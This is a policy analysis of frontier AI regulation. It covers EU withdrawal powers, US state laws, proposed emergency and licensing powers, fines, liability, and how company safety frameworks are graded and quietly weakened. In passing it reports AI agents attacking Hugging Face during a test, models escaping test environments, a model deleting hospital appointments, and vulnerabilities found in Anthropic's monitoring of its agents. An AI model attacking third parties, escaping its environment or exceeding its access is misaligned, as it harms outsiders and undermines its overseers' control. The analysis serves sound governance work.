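The American lawyers interviewed by Slaughter and May describe worries that a few officials make such decisions based more on personality than on procedure. Amazon, which had concerns about Mythos, reportedly dealt with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. Anthropic also had little chance of a quick appeal, because US export control law exempts most decisions from ordinary court review of agency action. A company can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional.

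### What the Commission can order

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can tell a provider to correct a breach of its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model under Article 92 and has a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no separate standard of evidence for withdrawing a model. But EU law requires these measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would presumably need a stronger case for a withdrawal than for a new safeguard.

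The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. A company that promised stronger protection against theft could not then drop the promise by publishing a new version of its policy. This may be the most useful part of the article, since the Commission could often get the changes it wants without withdrawing a model.

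The procedure is slower than a company's own decision. The AI Office normally has to request information, evaluate the model and hear the provider before the Commission acts. Providers usually get at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. They can challenge the final decision in the EU's General Court, but the measure stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A withdrawal would apply only in the EU, so the developer could keep selling the model and using it internally in America.

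### Why the state laws cannot stop a release

California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would both have prohibited some dangerous model releases. The laws now enacted in California, New York and Illinois contain no such prohibition. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) notes that SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to monitor customers who rented computing power.

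An attorney general might still get a release stopped under California's unfair competition law, which allows courts to order a business to end an unlawful practice. Breaking the safety framework that SB 53 requires could count as one. But SB 53 gives the state no grounds to intervene if a company follows its framework and describes the risks honestly, even if the framework permits a dangerous release.

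### Licences, emergency orders and court orders

None of the powers in this table is law.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The federal licensing body | The model has no approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Before release, or by emergency order |
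| FRONTIER Act, July version (bill) | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | By emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting other officials | A reported incident | After the incident |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The government, through an NSA review | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | Within 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
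| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage | After a court ruling |
| British committee's plan (recommendation) | A new regulator | Nobody can adequately control the risk | During training, before release or afterwards |

These proposals differ most in what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. The MONITOR Act's licensing system makes the developer wait for approval, so uncertainty delays the release, whereas an emergency power lets the developer go ahead until the government has evidence of danger. Current tests often leave a lot of uncertainty, so this difference matters more than which official signs the order.

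The SAFE draft combines the two approaches. Its sponsors promise both a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger and due process for developers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If Trump signed the act on 1 July 2027, the 18-month delay for most other duties would last until 1 January 2029. Until then, the secretary would have to decide on emergency orders without the regular evaluations that would later begin under the act.

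The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give officials more information about incidents. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident require no actual harm, but objects that the government could still act only on large events. Officials might receive a series of reports about models escaping their test environments and have no power to intervene until one escape threatened a catastrophe. Trahan's November revision keeps a power to block dangerous models, but its bill text had not appeared by 26 November.

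Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and to report incidents within 15 days. But it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

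Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for stopping a model. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would not qualify. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. As drafted, this would appear to rule out another suspension like the one in June.

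Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more in a November essay. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the essay calls for risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and for a government power to block models that fail independent tests. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for its proposals, since the only federal bill the company had promoted was the weaker October draft. Anthropic could resolve that doubt by supporting one of the stronger bills when Congress returns in January.

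The regulator proposed by the British committee could pause high-risk training or testing, and so intervene earlier than most of the American proposals allow. SCL reports that the committee wants rules on who may challenge the regulator's decisions, but would leave ministers to design the appeal procedure.

### Limits on the pace of development

Blocking a model would be too late if the danger comes from using it to build the next one. The SAFE draft would therefore let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities or of development inputs such as computing power, and require human oversight.

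Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, but limiting inputs may not be enough. Suppose CAISI lets a developer triple its computing power each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. If AI researchers make the developer's algorithms 27 times as efficient, instead of the usual three, its effective computing power grows 81-fold (3 × 27) and the developer stays within the limit. A limit on capabilities would cover this case, but only if CAISI could measure capabilities reliably.

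Human oversight is also hard to specify. If AI agents proposed 10,000 experiments a week and 50 researchers shared the approvals equally, each researcher would have 200 to review, or 12 minutes per experiment in a 40-hour week. The company could truthfully report that a person had approved every experiment, though few of the researchers would have understood what they approved. A useful rule would have to define which decisions need careful human review and how much time reviewers get.

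Any law on recursive self-improvement must also define it in a way that excludes the decades-old practice of using software to write better software. Lorica asks whether the term would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. He distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process for finding further improvements. The distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to apply to a faster training pipeline, which both produces a better model and makes the next round of research cheaper.

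One solution is to measure automated AI development before restricting it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Monitoring would give legislators a better basis for a limit, but automated development would continue in the meantime.

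Amodei suggests a simpler rule, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. An inspector could check a date more easily than a growth rate. But a 90-day wait would still allow up to four generations of models a year, and it wouldn't limit how much each one could improve on the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the suggested periods too short and thinks the policies would let companies come dangerously close to full self-improvement.

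Senator Sanders' bill would go furthest by permanently banning superintelligence. It has the same problem of definition, since a regulator would have to decide when a model surpasses people in enough ways to be superintelligent, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes.

### Fines compared with revenue

EU law allows larger fines than any other frontier AI law in force. A provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaks one of the main duties, ignores a request for information or obstructs an evaluation. According to Mondaq, the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

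California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also relies on lawsuits by its attorney general. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as introduced in 2025 would have allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. An AI developer would face these fines only if the government used the bill to regulate it as a supplier to essential services.

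Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That comes to about $178 million a day, or $124,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum fines with revenue at that rate.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Compared with $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes of revenue |
| RAISE Act (law, effective January 2027) | $3 million for a repeated violation | 24 minutes |
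| EU AI Act (law) | 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion, or 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | 0.6% of each day's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | 11% of each day's revenue |

The EU bases its fine on turnover in the previous financial year, so a fast-growing company would pay less than this comparison suggests. State fines could add up if a court counted many separate violations. Even so, a company could earn far more than $1 million by skipping a promised test to release a model a week early. The state penalties probably influence developers mainly through bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit.

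The Kill Switch Act's larger fine has a similar weakness. A company that would lose more than 11% of its revenue by obeying a shutdown order would lose less money by paying the fine. A court order would be harder to treat as a business expense because judges can increase the penalties for contempt until a company obeys. The Sanders bill avoids the problem by threatening to break companies up and imprison their executives.

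### Liability for harm

Liability lets people harmed by a model recover their losses, whereas a fine goes to the government. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its model causes also has a reason to prevent it, even if no legislator thought of that damage and no regulator has decided in advance which safeguards are adequate.

American courts can already apply ordinary negligence law to an AI developer, but the person suing has to show that the company was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Only the developer has most of the evidence. Congress has several proposals that would make such cases easier or clearer:

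- A 2025 Senate bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers and companies that deploy the systems, according to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025).
- Senate negotiators' draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
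- The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the attack by OpenAI's agents, a duty of care would probably require it to prove that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable developer would. That could be difficult in a new field with few agreed standards. Under the SAFE draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, Hugging Face might only have to show that the agents had attacked it and that OpenAI had not intended this.

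The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a person claiming under it must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. The British committee also wants it to be clearer who is responsible along the chain from the developer to the business that deploys its model.

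That chain is a problem for every liability rule. Suppose a hospital connects a model to its booking system, gives it more access than the developer recommended, and the model deletes patients' appointments. The developer can blame the hospital's settings, and the hospital can blame the model. Lorica considers this and insurance two of the main difficulties. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there is very little relevant loss history for frontier AI.

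Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Congress responded by requiring operators to carry insurance and limiting their total liability, and later made them share the cost of a large accident. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, though limiting their liability would also reduce their incentive to be careful. No company could pay for a disaster that killed many people, even if it were clearly liable. For the worst risks, liability can therefore supplement a power to stop a model but not replace it.

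### The case against stopping powers

Government delays can keep useful models from businesses and cyber defenders. The American AI Security Act, introduced by representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, limits these delays by giving the NSA a deadline for its review. If the review isn't finished on time, the developer may release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies if the agency fails to act, but a shortage of NSA staff could allow a dangerous model to be released. A better compromise might be to make the agency ask a judge for more time.

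Mistakes are harder to avoid. Suppose 2 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test detects 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. If the government stopped every flagged model, about 84% of those it stopped would be safe. These numbers are invented, but any test for a rare danger has this problem. One reply is that wrongly stopping a model is easier to reverse than wrongly allowing its release. A government can lift a mistaken order in days, but nobody can recall published weights or undo an epidemic. This is a stronger argument for short halts followed by closer testing than for permanent bans.

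Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry instead that case-by-case reviews could give dangerous companies an official "stamp of approval", because they argue that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model will become. Their argument supports limits on the whole field, which would reduce the need to judge each model correctly but would also stop more harmless work.

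The fear of political misuse has the best evidence behind it. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced the suspension of its models four months later. These events give a company good reason to worry about granting the same officials an emergency power, though neither proves that they acted in bad faith. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock acknowledges that broad rulemaking and shutdown powers would be the easiest for a president to use against a company he disliked. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gave this risk too much weight and public safety too little.

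US workplace law offers two ways to limit a power to stop a model. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, and the mine's owner can appeal afterwards. An ordinary workplace safety inspector has to ask a federal court for an order if the employer won't act. Anthropic's draft resembles the second. A blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is closer to the first, with emergency orders that go quickly to a judge. The mine inspector's power seems a better fit for a model that is already attacking other systems, since it can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a case. An order that expired after a few days unless a judge approved it would limit the harm from a false accusation.

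Without a new power to stop models, the government could still abuse its existing powers. In June it shut down access to Fable 5 under a law that wasn't specific to AI and gave Anthropic little chance of review. A new law could require evidence and a hearing, and could bar officials from using other powers to get around those protections.

President Trump is more concerned about competition. He sees AI as critical to America's global position and to the stock market, according to the Associated Press. An American halt would not apply to Chinese developers working in China, so American companies could lose their lead if halts were frequent or long. But the harm from one short halt looks modest. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion within a month of the June suspension. Limiting the pace of all American development would be a much larger concession, and would be easier to defend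 if China accepted a similar limit.

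## Whether company frameworks are a sound basis for law

SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice all attach legal duties to a kind of document that AI companies invented for themselves. This is a quick way to get decent rules if the documents are good, but if they are vague, the law mostly holds companies to vague promises. Several groups have tried to assess the documents, usually by grading what the companies publish.

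### How the frameworks score

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

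Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. None reached 25% on defining acceptable risk in a way that outsiders could check.

Stelling and her co-authors also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision any company had on each criterion. Often one company has already written a better commitment that the others haven't adopted, so inexperience in a young field only partly explains the low scores.

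METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, compares companies' policies without grading them. It lists nine elements that the policies tend to share, including plans for oversight and for updating the policy. A law requiring these elements therefore imposes little that is new to the leading companies. But policies can differ greatly in how they address the same element. For example, xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others.

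The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, including whistleblower policies and safety research. The table shows the grades for five American developers next to SaferAI's scores.

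| Developer | SaferAI's framework score, 2025 | Index grade for the framework, 2026 | Overall index grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two sets of framework grades put the companies in almost the same order but give very different impressions of how good the documents are, since a B- is respectable and 34% looks like a clear fail. Some companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments, but most of the gap probably comes from the different grading standards. The index uses framework indicators from SaferAI, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give them, while SaferAI measures companies against industries with decades of practice. Legislators can use these studies to compare frameworks, but not to determine whether any of them is good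 enough.

### Whether companies keep their promises

A company can write an excellent policy and ignore it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the eight promises those companies had made to the Biden administration. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

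The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. The other five must have averaged a little over half.

Those zeros are ambiguous because the companies had promised to protect their weights, but not to publish how. A company that has excellent security but doesn't disclose it gets the same score as a company with none. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and her co-authors also could not tell how much the promises had changed anyone's behaviour, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

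### What a score can't show

SaferAI's criteria measure whether a framework contains a process, not how good the process is. A company can score well for a clearly defined capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would stay below it. SaferAI also had to assume that companies do what their frameworks say. It points out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although xAI's framework had committed the company to sharing test results.

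Inspecting a company's systems can reveal flaws that nobody could find by reading its policy. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The graders have their own interests and opinions too. SaferAI discloses that it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then came third out of twelve. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. These views matter most for the "existential safety" grades, where reviewers had to judge plans for systems that don't exist yet. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

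Mistral, which came last overall, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, because their customers choose and build the safety controls. This objection has some merit, but Mistral had also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so by the time of SaferAI's assessment. Mistral has signed the EU Code, but frameworks written for the Code go mainly to the AI Office, so a company can comply with the Code and still receive a low public grade.

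Nobody has yet shown that a company with a better score causes less harm. OpenAI came second in both gradings, and a few weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows that a good relative grade guarantees little. It doesn't show that frameworks are useless, since a company with weaker models has fewer opportunities for an accident of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain. It adds that outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply with them, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standard external audit exists.

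### The case for building on company policies

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the academics whose advice shaped SB 53, called its approach "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management because they know their models best, requires them to disclose it, and checks their disclosures.

Companies' safety methods change, which is a strong reason for a law to refer to each company's current framework rather than copy its contents. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's first policy into a statute in 2023, developers might still have to run the fixed tests that Anthropic gave up a year later because the tests could miss new risks.

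Disclosure also gives legislators evidence to use. SaferAI could compare twelve frameworks only because the companies had published them, and its results suggest where the law could already require more. A company that copied the best existing provisions would score 75% on risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, while the median company scores 20%. The same approach would score only 39% on analysing risk and deciding how much is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that banks and nuclear operators have used for years, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

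If they are right, a legislature could require internal audit and a senior risk officer now, and leave the methods for measuring risk more open until researchers improve them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having a senior risk officer. Using company frameworks this way is better than simply making each company obey its own, because a good idea from one company becomes a requirement for all of them.

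The approach depends on verification, though, and California has so far relied more on trusting companies. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The group quotes Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues defend the law as a critical first step but say that it shouldn't be the last.

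Companies may also disclose least where the state most needs information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that revealing training data may expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims, so it can be rational to break the disclosure law and risk the smaller penalty. A frontier developer has a similar problem if its tests suggest that a model comes close to helping with a weapon, because anyone who later sues could use a plain written record as evidence. The EU reduces the problem by having developers send full reports to a regulator instead of publishing them, but the public then has to trust the regulator.

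### Companies that loosen their own limits

Critics of laws based on company frameworks usually object that companies set their own limits and relax them when competition gets harder. There is now fairly good evidence that companies do relax them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and that some of them cited what competitors might do.

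*Silent Revision* (2026), by Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the roughly 300 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research compared with 2020–2024 rates, and gave a doubling as an example. The later version compares progress only with "historical rates". When it announced that version, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

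These figures need some caution because Anthropic's Claude models did most of the coding, including the coding of Anthropic's own policies, and no second person coded independently. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled disputes while also holding the hypothesis being tested. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments and classed 77% and 78% of the changes as weakenings, compared with 85% in Zhu's codes for the same sample. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but most changes in the sample were weakenings in all three sets of codes.

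Companies can fairly argue that weakening a commitment sometimes improves it. A threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may have turned out to be unworkable, and if companies could never relax their policies, they would promise only what was easy to deliver. But outsiders need to be able to tell whether a company has learned from experience or is backsliding, and at present they often can't. Zhu found that when companies published some explanation of a revision, the explanation clearly identified only 36% of the substantive changes and gave no hint of another 30%. Companies also failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

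A company can satisfy SB 53's duty to justify a material change, or the Code's duty to provide a changelog, with a few general paragraphs. Zhu proposes also requiring it to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information and take almost no effort to produce, although readers would still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but not of the largest, version 3.0.

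Better changelogs wouldn't stop companies from loosening their frameworks. A law can address the competitive pressure to do so because it also binds a company's rivals, so the company can no longer argue that restraint only helps them. But this works only if the law sets a minimum standard. SB 53 requires each developer to follow its own framework, so all of them could lower their standards at the same time and still comply. Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk regardless of what their frameworks contain. The objection to basing law on company frameworks is therefore much stronger against the American state laws than against the AI Act.

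### Whether the companies are writing the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators end up serving the industry they are meant to control. It can happen without bribery, because officials who get most of their information from a few companies, and hope to work for them one day, may come to see problems as the companies do.

Frontier AI has many of the conditions for regulatory capture. The companies hold most of the expertise, some of them draft bills, and people move easily between the companies, research groups and government. Companies' lobbying also doesn't always match what they say about safety. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI made reassuring public statements that diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

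SB 53 shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final bill left out the shutdown requirement of its predecessor, SB 1047, which critics had called technically infeasible and an obstacle to publishing weights. Large developers presumably preferred the bill without it, but the critics were also partly right, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have let the attorney general make rules under the act, whereas the final one only has the Department of Technology send recommendations to legislators. A technical reason for that change is harder to think of, though there may have been a constitutional or political one. The change certainly left developers with more freedom.

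The companies also don't seem to get everything they want. Meta refused to sign the EU Code and xAI accepted only one chapter, which suggests the industry didn't write the text to suit itself. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had stopped tracking the closely related risk of persuasion a few months earlier.

Legislators have to talk to developers to understand the technology they are regulating, so they need other ways to avoid capture. They can get a second opinion from people who don't depend on the companies, and AISI is useful here even without legal powers. They can also publish who proposed which wording, so that readers could check whether a change solved a real problem or only helped the company that suggested it.

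### The opposite complaint

Other critics think the laws require too much. They argue that governments shouldn't make frameworks compulsory if nobody knows whether they reduce risk, especially when large companies can absorb the cost and smaller competitors can't.

Any compliance cost that doesn't grow with a company takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies. For example, if compliance took a hypothetical 20 specialists at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of revenue for a company with revenue of $65 billion, 2% for one that just passes California's $500 million threshold, and 12.5% for a start-up with revenue of $80 million.

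California, New York and Illinois have largely met this objection, since a start-up of that size wouldn't have to write a framework. The EU hasn't, because its duties for models with systemic risk apply regardless of the developer's revenue. Mistral told Axios that it worries about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The EU's rules could help bring that about if only a few rich developers can afford to follow them.

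Smaller companies can evidently write good commitments, though. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest. G42 scored 90% for promising a yearly external audit, while OpenAI scored 50% on the same criterion. But promising strict treatment of dangerous models is easier for a company that is unlikely to build one soon.

The lack of evidence is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that would be hard to undo, but it is a poor argument against disclosure, which is needed to get that evidence. The leading developers were writing frameworks before any law required it, so publishing them costs little extra. Audits and licences cost more and need better evidence to justify them.

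### Whether the law has changed voluntary standards

Law could raise voluntary standards by setting a minimum for companies that do little. It could freeze them if lawyers become nervous about changing a document that now has legal force. Or it could lower them if companies decide that compliance is enough. The 2023 promises to the White House allowed for this, because they were to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

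No systematic study seems to have examined yet whether companies comply with SB 53 or the Code. The closest thing is Zhu's record of framework revisions, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It shows six revisions before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and six after.

| Substantive changes to commitments | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |
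| Strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Newly added | 52 | 121 |

Strengthened and new commitments together rose from 43% of all changes to 59%. Most of that rise comes from a single revision by Meta, without which the share would have risen to about 48%. Counting changes also gives a trivial new commitment the same weight as the loss of a vital old one.

Meta's revision is the best candidate for an example of law raising standards. The company added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11. Its framework now covers loss of control, for which the 2025 version had no threshold. Meta had refused to sign the Code, but it can't opt out of SB 53, which lists loss of control as a route to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute also noted that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But Meta may have had other reasons for its changes, such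 as plans for more capable models, and the institute includes it among the companies that weakened their pledges to pause.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its framework offers evidence for both sides. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation two months after the Code required signatories, including Google, to cover that risk. Stelling and colleagues show that the revision also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and cut a list of what the company's monitoring would draw on. The framework became broader but vaguer, as one would expect if the company had to cover more topics but didn't want to be held to the details. Other explanations also fit.

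This example also shows why 1 January 2026 is a poor dividing line. Google made the revision before that date, but it had already signed the Code, and SB 53 was a week from becoming law. Companies prepare for legislation early, so some of its effect may come before that date.

There is little sign that companies have frozen their frameworks. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI's main framework did not change for well over a year after April 2025, but in August 2026 an attack by the company's own models, rather than legal advice, led it to promise a new one.

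Commitments do seem to move from voluntary policies into legal documents. When Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, it transferred its promises about security audits to its legal compliance document. Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect the removal of the promises from one document with their addition to the other. Anthropic lists four versions of the compliance document between December 2025 and July 2026 but has withdrawn the first three, so readers can see what the company says it changed but cannot check it. Moving a commitment into a legal document may make it more enforceable, but the commitment may also be weakened in the process without anyone noticing.

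xAI raises a more direct question about compliance. Its revision of June 2026 weakened or removed 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10, and Zhu found no published account of the changes. It isn't certain that this document is xAI's legal framework under SB 53, and the act doesn't define the "material modification" that a company has to justify. But California's attorney general would have good grounds to ask.

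There is even less evidence about the EU Code. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared 18 models from signatories with 21 from other developers. Signatories averaged 27.6 for transparency, marginally above the others' 26.3. They disclosed more about how people may use their models but less about training data and computing power, probably because more of the other developers publish their models' weights. The comparison covers documentation, not safety, and signatories may differ from other developers in many other ways.

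A more convincing test would compare each company's commitments that the law covers with those it doesn't. If SB 53 raised standards, promises about internal use should have become firmer after 2025, while promises on subjects outside the act should have changed less. The result would still be rough because there are so few companies. The AI Office could make a similar comparison for the Code, since it receives every update to the signatories' frameworks.
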